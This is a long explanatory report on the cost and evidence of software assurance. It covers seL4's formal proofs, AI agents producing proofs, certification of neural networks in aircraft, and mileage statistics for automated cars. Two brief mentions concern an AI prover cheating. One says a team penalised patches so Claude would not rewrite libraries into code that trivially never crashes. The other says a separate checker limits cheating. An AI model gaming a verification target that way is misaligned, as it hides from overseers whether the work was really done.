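A laboratory that validates encryption software reads the code and runs a limited number of tests. Formal verification can cover every possible input, but for decades it took so much work that hardly any software in practical use was verified this way. seL4 is an operating system kernel whose developers finished a machine-checked proof of its C code in 2009. There are unusually good records of how much work the proof took and how much more later changes required.

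A kernel controls the hardware directly, so a fault in it can affect every program on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel kept as small as possible. It manages memory, processor time and messages between programs, and leaves almost all device drivers to ordinary programs. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that built it, counts 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code in the 2009 version. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C.

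### From specification to code

The developers wrote two specifications. The abstract one, 4,900 lines long, defines what each kernel operation must do, and the executable one, 13,000 lines long, defines how. For example, when the kernel chooses which program to run next, the abstract specification permits any program that is ready. The executable specification has the kernel search queues in order of priority and take the first ready program. The C code implements this search with pointers and machine words.

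The developers proved that the C code does only what the executable specification permits, and that the executable specification does only what the abstract one permits. The C code therefore never does anything the abstract specification forbids.

To prove each link, the developers assumed that the two versions of the kernel start in matching states and showed that every operation leaves them in matching states. This works only if the kernel's data are consistent beforehand, so the developers also had to prove more than 150 invariants, which are facts that every operation must preserve, such as that kernel objects never overlap in memory. Proving these invariants took about 80% of the effort of linking the two specifications.

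The proof rules out crashes and endless loops in the kernel, even when a malicious program is running on it. Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the proof began in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144. Most were simple mistakes such as typos, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, hardware and cache management were correct. The team later removed the assumption about the compiler. microkerneldude, a blog by one of seL4's creators, describes an automatic tool chain that checks the compiled kernel against the C code. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the team, describes further proofs that a program on seL4 cannot change or learn another program's data without permission. Those proofs do not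 cover timing, so they do not rule out every covert channel, and no proof can show that the specification describes what users want.

### What the proof cost

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into languages, tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and the other 11 were specific to seL4. LOCK's security core had taken about 105 person-years, with a proof that covered only the design.

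The team expected a similar kernel to take 8 person-years the next time, 6 of them for the proof. A standard cost model gave an estimate of 4 person-years for an ordinary kernel of that size with no assurance. Eight person-years is also well within the range for level A, the strictest level of aircraft software. At the Eurocontrol study's rates, 8,700 lines of level A code would take 3 to 13 person-years. The 8 person-years is only a forecast, though, and it assumes people with rare skills.

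The developers also quoted an industry rule of thumb that Common Criteria certification at EAL6, the second-highest level, costs $10,000 per line of code. At that rate, certifying seL4 would cost $87 million and provide weaker evidence about the code than the proof does. The rule may be wrong by a large factor, and the certification price includes outside evaluators. But the proof was almost certainly cheaper, because the whole project took about 25 person-years, which would cost $87 million only if each person-year cost about $3.5 million.

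### Re-proving the kernel after a change

A proof applies only to the version of the kernel that the engineers verified. Incremental credit is unusually reliable here because, after a change, the engineers can rerun the proof checker to see which proofs are still valid. An avionics supplier needs a change impact analysis to find out which of its earlier evidence is still valid.

How much work the failed proofs cause depends heavily on what changed:

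| Change to seL4 | Size | Cost of re-proving |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation | Small | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A system call that combines existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the prototype's code modified, another 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

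A capability is a token that lets a program use a kernel object, such as a block of memory or a message channel. A reply capability lets a program answer a message once, and the kernel then deletes it. Before reply capabilities were added, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only in a few carefully controlled operations, and many invariants depended on this. With reply capabilities, it also did so while passing messages, so the team had to prove that the conditions for safe creation and deletion held on many new paths through the code. Some of the conditions did not hold, so the team changed invariants and re-proved them for the whole kernel.

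Per line of code, reply capabilities took at least five times as much effort to re-prove as the interrupts and page tables. A large feature that leaves the central invariants intact can take less effort than a small one that breaks them, so the number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much incremental credit a product deserves.

### Features and processors that waited for proof

seL4 has run on some processors years before its proofs covered them. By 2018 the kernel ran on seven processor architectures, but the full set of proofs was current on only one, the 32-bit ARMv7. A version for Arm's 64-bit design already existed. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends the proofs, reported the correctness proof for that version in 2024 and finished the confidentiality proof in August 2026. Buyers of 64-bit Arm chips waited at least six years for the correctness proof and eight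 for the confidentiality proof.

The largest new feature is support for mixed-criticality systems, which car makers need. In these systems, critical and less critical tasks share a processor under strict time limits. Proofcraft finished the correctness proof in June 2026, after years of work, and so far only for RISC-V processors. The long wait created extra work. Proofcraft's *seL4 verification roadmap* explains that engineers had to update the proofs of every verified configuration whenever they changed the kernel, and could not easily use improved proof tools on the separate mixed-criticality branch.

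Proof also restricted what the kernel could do. The confidentiality proof originally required developers to set each security domain's share of processor time before compiling the kernel, and those shares could not change while the system ran. Virtual machines that needed extra processor time to start could not get it. Proofcraft lifted this restriction in 2026 with a new, proved interface.

Multicore support has taken longest. The 2009 proof assumed that nothing else changes the kernel's data while the kernel is running, which is false if a second core can run kernel code at the same time. NICTA (2010), the research centre that then housed the project, considered a "multikernel", with a separate copy of seL4 on each core and the memory divided between them. An early research project extended the correctness proof to a version of this design with relatively little effort. But the verified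 kernel was still limited to one core when Klein (2018), in *A Concurrency Model for seL4*, pointed out that even phones had several. Lewis (2024), in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, called seL4 the world's most highly assured kernel, but added in a footnote that this holds "only when running on a single core".

seL4's *Development Roadmap* schedules the multikernel proof for the third quarter of 2028, 19 years after the original proof. Aviation authorities approved a level A multicore computer in 2021, on the weaker evidence of tests and analysis. Even in 2028, seL4 will have no proof for a single kernel shared by all cores, which Mcleod, in *Multiprocessing on seL4 with verified kernels*, describes as "still a long way away". Money explains part of the delay, since the roadmap notes that more funding could speed up some of the work.

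In the meantime, users who needed a newer processor or feature could run seL4 without the proof. This is a mild form of displacement, because the unproved versions share most of their design and much of their code with the proved ones.

### The HACMS drone and helicopter

A system built on seL4 can go into use without proofs of all its software. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), using a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

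In 2013, DARPA's red team, professional attackers hired to test the aircraft, hacked the original helicopter. They gained enough control to crash it or send it wherever they liked.

Engineers then rebuilt the mission computer, which talks to the ground station and directs the separate flight computer. They first moved its software, unchanged, into a virtual machine on seL4. This let them split the software into isolated parts with narrow channels between them, though the move added no security by itself. They then rewrote the critical parts, such as encryption and communication with the ground, in a programming language that prevents memory errors. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in its own virtual machine. Boeing's engineers, who were not proof specialists, did most of this work. The helicopter first flew with seL4 in July 2015, 16 months after the kernel first ran on its hardware,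 according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*.

In February 2017 the red team attacked the helicopter in flight. They had all the code and documents, and full control of the Linux partition from the start. One attack used rogue camera software, and another used a virus on a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. The attackers compromised some subsystems but could not affect the flight. DARPA was confident enough to have two test pilots on board.

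This is good evidence for partitioning, because the attackers started inside the weakest part and still could not get out. Even with this isolation, an attacker who controlled the camera software could send false data to the mission software, which had to check whatever it received. The engineers had proofs about the kernel and some of the code that connects the parts, but only an informal argument for the rest of the aircraft. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* claims that such systems can cost less than traditional testing but gives no figures.

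Boeing could also install newer camera software without repeating the kernel proofs, as long as the mission software kept checking the data it received.

### AI systems that write proofs

seL4's developers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof by hand. AI systems have recently taken over much of this kind of work. They can't cheat easily, because a small, separate program checks every step and rejects a wrong proof.

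Progress has been fast. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert reported that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps but needed a human "project manager". In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that proved 52% of 660 theorems from seL4. The best earlier result was 27%, on a different selection of theorems. Both figures probably overstate how much labour the models would have saved, because the theorems already existed, and finding the right invariants had been a large part of the original work. Zhang and colleagues also gave their model relevant definitions and lemmas.

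*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that by July, a general coding agent using Claude Opus 4.7 had proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs. People had proved these lemmas before, so the model may have seen some of the proofs in training. The agent also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet carried over to Lean, a different proof system.

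The closest comparison with seL4 is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026). The two MIT researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The proof runs to 1.6 million lines and took 102 days, including the time to build the framework. If only the two of them worked on it, that is less than seven person-months. The proof covers eight cores, the start-up code and the assembly code, all of which seL4's 2009 proof left out.

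However, the xv6 proof does not show that every operation finishes or that programs cannot learn each other's data, and seL4 has proofs of both. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also designed the overall plan and were heavily involved in writing the specifications, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. Still, if two experts can verify a multicore kernel in 102 days, seL4's 2028 date may be pessimistic.

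AI should also make proofs easier to keep current. The xv6 team has already moved its entire proof from one proof system to another. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex repaired the proof of a garbage collector, a program that reclaims unused memory, after an extension that let programs change stored data. The paper calls this supervised maintenance, not autonomous proof. If repairs become easy enough, developers could re-prove each release.

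### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem showed that AI can produce proofs for ordinary software on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

Many open-source projects already have fuzz harnesses, small test programs that feed random data into a library to make it crash. The team used these instead of writing a new specification for each library. Its software turned each harness into a theorem that the test never fails, which Claude then had to prove. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the new version. The team penalised patches so that Claude would not simply rewrite a program into something that could never crash. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, some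 of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proofs are limited to 239 test programs, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and programs that run a single thread on a RISC-V processor. Most computers and phones have x86 or Arm processors, so the proofs generally don't apply to the compiled code that people run.

Other teams are removing this last limit. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete x86 program. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) proves key security properties of the Signal messaging protocol in its unmodified Arm machine code, including that past messages stay secret if an attacker later steals a key.

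Agents do not always finish, though. *Vero*, a benchmark from August 2026, asked them to write software for 43 repositories and prove that it met its specifications. The best agent, GPT-5.5, met 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 repositories. A strict assurance rule would reject the other 16, even if each lacked only one proof. Stronger models have appeared since.

### Deciding what to prove

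A correct proof can still miss an obvious bug. Lim and colleagues give the example of a library that reads data from a stream. Its fuzz harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it, and a proof shows that this never crashes. But the library limits each read to the total length of the stream instead of the part that remains. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The proof does not cover this, because the harness never reads twice.

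Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every legal sequence of calls to a library, and have published them for 29 libraries. Proofs about these harnesses would cover every program that uses the library correctly. But the proofs would be harder because the prover has to reason about arbitrarily long sequences, and the agents' computing costs are already a concern.

People still have to check that the theorem is the right one. Nobody has to read Signal's 6.5 million lines of proof, but the proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, roughly three times the length of seL4's C code. Other projects could reuse the processor description, but each new program needs its own specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) also describes specification and modelling as the new bottleneck. Tolmach and Klaus's company sells verification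 services, but the library example supports their view.

It may be impossible to write a specification for a learned model. Researchers have proved narrow properties of small neural networks, but nobody can define good medical advice the way seL4's 4,900-line specification defines a kernel. Proofs that are easier to produce can still help with the software around the model. Under the xv6 theorem, for example, a user can run an unverified program in a sandbox. The kernel stays safe and the program cannot open or change the user's files, but it can print anything on the screen, so an AI model run this way could still give wrong advice.

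## Neural networks in aircraft

The tests of airliner software and the proof of seL4 both start from a written description of what the program must do. A neural network gets its behaviour from examples. To build one that spots other aircraft in camera images, developers mark the aircraft in a set of images and run a training program that adjusts the network's parameters until its answers match the marks well enough. Nobody writes down how to tell a distant glider from a speck of cloud. Aviation authorities have therefore needed a new means of compliance, which they are still developing.

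### Why tracing and coverage fail

Under DO-178C, developers trace each detailed requirement to code and tests. "Spot a glider a mile away" works as a high-level requirement for a network, but no detailed requirement explains why one parameter is 0.37 rather than 0.52. Bas Gouverneur, then chief executive of the Swiss company Daedalean, says in AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* that training adjusts millions of parameters, too many for a person to trace their effect on the output.

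Structural coverage is just as uninformative. In an ordinary program, a branch that never ran during testing may hide an error. A network does the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a picture of empty sky can exercise all the code without showing whether the network would detect a glider. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can give 100% coverage. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, which have an interest in getting networks approved, but the point follows from how networks compute.

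### Learning assurance

Under EASA's replacement, learning assurance, the developer has to show that it found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network will perform well enough on inputs it has never seen. The steps form a W, made of two Vs. One V covers the usual path from system requirements through design to verification, and the other covers data, training and testing of the trained model.

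The developer of a traffic detector first defines the weather, light, terrain and altitudes in which the detector will work. It then shows that its images cover those conditions and that people have labelled the images correctly. It keeps separate sets of images for training, for tuning and for the final test. After training, it measures the network's errors, estimates how much worse the network might do on new images, and checks the effect of disturbances such as dirt on the lens. Finally, it freezes the parameters, moves the network to the aircraft's computer and shows that the move has not degraded the network's behaviour. The software that runs the network still has to meet DO-178C.

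Testing can support only modest claims about how rarely a network fails. If a network passes all of n independent tests, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 tests with no failures, and showing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion. Successive frames of one video don't count as independent tests, because a network that misses a glider in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

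This arithmetic helps explain EASA's caution. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will initially accept no networks at assurance levels A or B, where failures could be catastrophic or hazardous. It also refuses to lower a network's level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

EASA (2026) uses a separate scale for how much an application leaves to people: Level 1 is assistance to a human user, Level 2 is automatic decisions or actions under human oversight, and Level 3 is automation with little or no human intervention in real time. A traffic detector that only alerts the pilot belongs at Level 1.

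The FAA worries that the industry's draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the network they install. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as expected error and sensitivity to small input changes, and to show that the installed system meets them. An industry specialist quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* argues that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice". This would spare developers a separate process for networks. But behaviour is hard to verify on rare inputs, and evidence about the training data is one of the few ways to judge whether developers paid any attention to those inputs.

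### Guidance still in draft

EASA published guidance for Level 1 in December 2021 and extended it to Level 2 in March 2024. In June 2026 it proposed a version that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

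The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, set up a joint committee in 2019. The committee is writing a single document, ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, which the FAA and EASA could both accept as they do DO-178C. EUROCAE once gave 31 December 2025 as the target date. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that they were aiming for June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

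Even if the committee meets the new date, the standard will have taken about seven years, and the first edition will cover only levels C and D. The members could not agree on guidance for A and B.

Companies can apply for approval before the standard exists, as they could with multicore processors. The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects, and it has agreed with Collins on a method of compliance for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces a calculation that needs more computing power. Since the pilot can ignore its advice, the network needs only level D assurance. Collins chose this modest function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence a network needs without putting a flight at much risk.

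### Daedalean's traffic detector

Daedalean, founded in 2016, has gone through this process from the beginning. It helped EASA develop learning assurance, then worked with the US avionics maker Avidyne to design PilotEye, a camera system that warns pilots of small planes about birds, gliders, drones and other traffic. Many of these transmit no signal that existing traffic receivers can detect.

| Date | Event | Time since first joint report |
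|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | First joint report with EASA | – |
| December 2021 | Avidyne applies to the FAA, with EASA reviewing in parallel | 1 year 9 months |
| April 2022 | Both authorities issue project-specific papers on certification | 2 years 1 month |
| June 2025 | Two of four audits reported complete | 5 years 3 months |
| January 2026 | Destinus, a defence company, completes its purchase of Daedalean | 5 years 10 months |

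Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes* gives the date of the application, and AIN (2025) gives the number of audits. A third audit was due to start in summer 2025.

The expected certification date kept slipping. Daedalean originally planned to get level C approval for traffic detection in 2023, followed in 2024 by a level B system that could land the plane in an emergency. *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics* (Thurber, 2022) also reported 2023. *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* (Warwick) gave early 2025. In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), Gouverneur was aiming for the end of 2025.

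Destinus (2026) calls Daedalean's technology "certified" but does not name a certificate, and there seems to be no public record of one. The last confirmed step towards certification therefore came three and a half years after the application. By December 2026, five years had passed since the application, and six years and nine months since the first joint report.

Not all of this time counts as time-to-certify, because Daedalean was still developing the product and collecting training images. A lack of guidance also cannot explain the whole delay, because both authorities had set out their approach by April 2022. But the company was still working out what the guidance required in practice, which should take later applicants less time.

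Meanwhile, Daedalean sold to customers who did not need a certificate. Gouverneur told Scerri that the company was very active in unmanned and uncertified military markets, and called them "excellent proving grounds". After the sale to Destinus, which makes cruise missiles and interceptor drones, Gouverneur took charge of its military programmes. Destinus says civil work will continue, and rising defence budgets might have drawn Daedalean towards military work anyway. Still, the supplier moved part of its effort to buyers who did not need certification. A count of users would miss this form of displacement, because private pilots did not install uncertified detectors in large numbers.

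### Proofs about ACAS Xu

Formal verification could in principle provide the evidence that testing cannot. The best-known attempt to verify neural networks this way involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and picks one of five outputs: no alert, or a weak or strong turn left or right. An early design looked up the answer in tables of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for an avionics computer. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the tables, and together these take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, six layers of 50 nodes and about 13,000 parameters.

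Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks. One is that the network must never choose "no alert" when an intruder is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, and both aircraft are flying fast towards each other. They proved this for 42 networks in a total of 28,156 seconds, or about 11 minutes per network. The proof covers every combination of distance, angle and speed within the property's ranges.

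The difficulty comes from the nodes, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which case applies at every node, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, but 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. The tool postpones choosing a case for each node as long as possible and rules out whole groups of combinations that the input ranges make impossible.

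The tool also found that 35 of the 36 networks tested violated another property, which required that "no alert" never be the lowest-rated option when the intruder is far away and much slower.

Newer tools settle most of these properties in seconds. But each property concerns a single decision, so the proofs don't show that two aircraft following the networks' advice for a minute will miss each other. The proofs also generally assume exact arithmetic, whereas a flight computer rounds its results.

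*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) describes a practical use for incomplete proofs. The design uses the networks where they provably agree with the original tables, and keeps the relevant part of the tables for use elsewhere. This saves less memory than using the networks alone, but the designers don't have to trust a network where its proof fails.

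### What provability costs in accuracy

Whether a tool can verify a network depends at least as much on the range of inputs as on the network's size, because a narrow range fixes most nodes in one state and leaves few combinations to check. In 2022, VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, added tests on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. VGG-16 is about 10,000 times the size of one ACAS Xu network, but the tests allow only very small changes to an image. Large language models can have more than a thousand times as many parameters as VGG-16.

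Developers can train a neural network so that its properties are easier to prove. Verification tools often track the range of values that each node can take. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, and one node computes x while another computes −x. Their sum is always 0, but a tool that uses only the two ranges calculates that the sum lies between −2 and 2. Such overestimates grow from layer to layer until the tool can prove nothing. Certified training penalises parameters that produce wide ranges, which makes proofs possible but limits the patterns the network can learn.

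*CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) measured the loss by comparing the main methods under equal conditions. The rounded figures below are for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories. The last column gives the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and provably still would if each colour value changed by up to the stated amount, on a scale from 0 to 255.

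| Training | Change allowed | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct and provably stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | Over 95% | Close to 0% |
| Certified | 2 | About 79% | About 64% |
| Certified | 8 | About 54% | About 35% |

A developer who wants proofs against the smaller change has to accept at least four times as many errors on ordinary pictures. With proofs against the larger change, the network gets nearly half of those pictures wrong. The proof guarantees only that small changes to a particular picture won't alter the answer, not that the network will recognise the next glider.

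Networks lose less accuracy when the guarantee is statistical. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) classified many noisy copies of each picture and took the most common answer. Using large networks that other teams had already trained, this gave 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. But this result uses a different measure of the allowed change, so it is not directly comparable with the table. The method also has to run the network thousands of times per picture, which would be too slow for a small avionics computer that must warn a pilot within seconds.

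These losses are specific to image networks and this kind of property. The ACAS Xu networks needed no special training because they have only five inputs, while even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor can make proofs about the network unnecessary. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the idea in the 1990s as the Simplex design, which let engineers try new control software on a running system with a verified backup. ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, applies the idea to aircraft. It describes one or more recovery functions, a switch, and a monitor that checks the aircraft's state. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is also exploring monitors as a means of compliance.

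Suppose that a neural network steers a small drone that must not cross a boundary. The backup simply brakes to a hover. If the drone flies at speed v, brakes at a rate a, and needs a time t to react, it needs this distance to stop:

d = vt + v²/2a

A drone flying at 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 4 metres per second squared, needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres to stop. If its measured position may be wrong by 5 metres, the monitor has to switch to the backup 65 metres from the boundary. The drone then stops in time whatever command the network gives. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch, the backup, and the sensors and brakes they depend on.

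This works because the engineers can compute a safe region and the backup keeps the drone inside that region from any point where the backup might take over. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system applies the same logic to human pilots. It compares the predicted flight path with a terrain map and, at the last moment before a predicted collision, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

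The monitor removes some capability because the network can no longer fly fast near the boundary. At 10 metres per second, it could come within 22.5 metres of it. The calculation also depends on its assumptions. If a tailwind halves the drone's deceleration, the drone needs 110 metres to stop and ends up 45 metres beyond the boundary.

PilotEye fails the first condition. A monitor could detect that the network had missed a glider only by locating the glider itself, and a simple sensor that could do that would make the network unnecessary. A radio receiver can check the network against aircraft that transmit their position, but the pilot needs the camera least for those aircraft. Developers can instead monitor for images that differ from the training data, but such a monitor usually relies on statistics or another network, so it has the same problem of weak evidence.

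Landing guidance is an intermediate case. A monitor could compare the camera's estimate of the plane's position with satellite navigation and signal the pilot to climb away if the two disagree. But one reason to install camera guidance is that satellite signals can be jammed or faked, which would leave the monitor without a reliable position for comparison. Climbing away is normally safe, but a plane with a failed engine may be unable to climb, and one that is almost out of fuel may not have enough for another approach.

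## Automated driving

A runtime monitor cannot detect that a camera has missed a glider, and it has similar difficulty detecting a missed pedestrian. Developers of automated cars therefore rely heavily on evidence from the miles their cars have driven and the crashes they have had. This evidence builds up slowly because the worst crashes are rare, and a software update may invalidate some of it.

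### Miles without a death

Suppose that a car has the same small probability F of a fatal failure in every mile, and that the miles are independent. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, or about e^(−Fn). To rule out a rate of F or worse with confidence C, the test has to be long enough that such a car would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C. This gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / F

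At 95% confidence the numerator is about 3, which is where the 3/n rule for aircraft networks comes from.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied this formula to US roads, where 1.09 people had died per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

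That is the best case. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers and the company wanted to measure their death rate to within 20%, it would need 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common. About 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the reported human rate.

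Aviation has a stricter target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. For this target, the formula gives 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a target ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

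Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result with a different argument. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for t hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failure. Showing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. The target is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

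Western aviation authorities avoid the problem by not asking for statistics on design faults (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*). They accept evidence of good engineering practice instead, such as compliance with DO-178C. This is harder to justify for automated cars, because their key functions rely on machine learning and the established ways of checking software work poorly on it.

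### How an update resets the count

The formula assumes that the car stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it could be. To rule this out by testing, engineers have to run the repaired version for a long time. If every version counts as a new system, RAND's fleet of 100 cars needs another 12.5 years for each one, so a company that releases software every month could never certify any of it.

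Engineers have tried to get around this by extrapolating from the faults they have already fixed. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six experimental programs. For one of them, the last fault they would have to fix to meet their stricter ten-hour target would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because frequent faults appear first, and the remaining ones are harder to find and less worth fixing. In their example, a military control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

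Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several US cities, had driven over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and 271 million by the end of June, according to Waymo. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would cover RAND's distance in 16 months. Human drivers in the same cities have about 0.21 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, so 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to match them on that measure. Waymo drives that far in less than a month. A fleet of this size could therefore produce useful evidence about each monthly version, but only after that version was already carrying passengers.

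### Carrying confidence to the next version

Starting from zero also ignores whatever engineers knew before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a conservative Bayesian method, in which the assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend. They might be 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Many probability distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test. Here, that distribution puts the other 10% on a car that only just misses the required safety level, because such a car is the hardest to detect by testing.

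If the assessor is 90% confident in the car before the test, the odds in its favour are 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence means raising them to 19 to 1, roughly double, which takes 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, the odds are 1 to 9 and have to improve 171-fold. That takes 476 million miles without a death, far more than RAND's figure.

Zhao and colleagues then ask what happens after an update. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. The distance the new version needs depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse:

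| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor had strong independent reasons to trust the old version but has only the comparison as a reason to trust the new one. So this form of incremental credit saves a lot of testing only if the company is almost certain that the update did no harm.

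It is hard to be that certain about a retrained network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers it probably infeasible to use data from earlier versions of machine-learning components, because nobody can explain the models well enough. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence partly on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. Bishop and colleagues are less hopeful, arguing that such a subsystem does not make the statistical demonstration any easier, since its effectiveness depends on the particular car it monitors.

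The same difficulty arises when the conditions change but the software does not. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through the example of a car that has driven safely in winter and must now drive in summer. Although the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence adds less and less. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

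Waymo reports driving 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a crash that caused serious injury. Human drivers would have had an average of about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of the same record. Confidence in Waymo's safety in Atlanta therefore depends mostly on evidence from other cities.

These methods also need detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study logs that record each failure of a monitor but not whether it missed a hazard or braked unnecessarily. They find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to interpret them cautiously.

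### Simulation and staged release

By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 36 times the distance RAND calculated, but had driven only about 20 million on real roads. Computers can easily supply the miles, but the simulated car may not fail in the same situations as the real one, or as often. The simulator has to reproduce what the sensors detect, how other road users react, and how often dangerous situations arise. Developers can save more time by simulating mainly the rare, dangerous scenarios, but then they depend even more on an accurate model of how rare those scenarios are. They can check the simulator against minor incidents on real roads, but there are very few deaths to check it against.

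Bishop and colleagues analyse staged release, in which a company starts with a few cars and expands the fleet as long as nothing goes wrong. The regulator asks only whether the fleet is likely to get through the next period without an accident, instead of asking for proof of the lifetime death rate. For an assessor with no prior opinion who has seen 9 million miles without an accident, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 90% chance that the next million will also be accident-free. More safe driving extends the distance that can be predicted with the same confidence, but a growing fleet covers that distance sooner, so the regulator may have to limit how fast the fleet grows.

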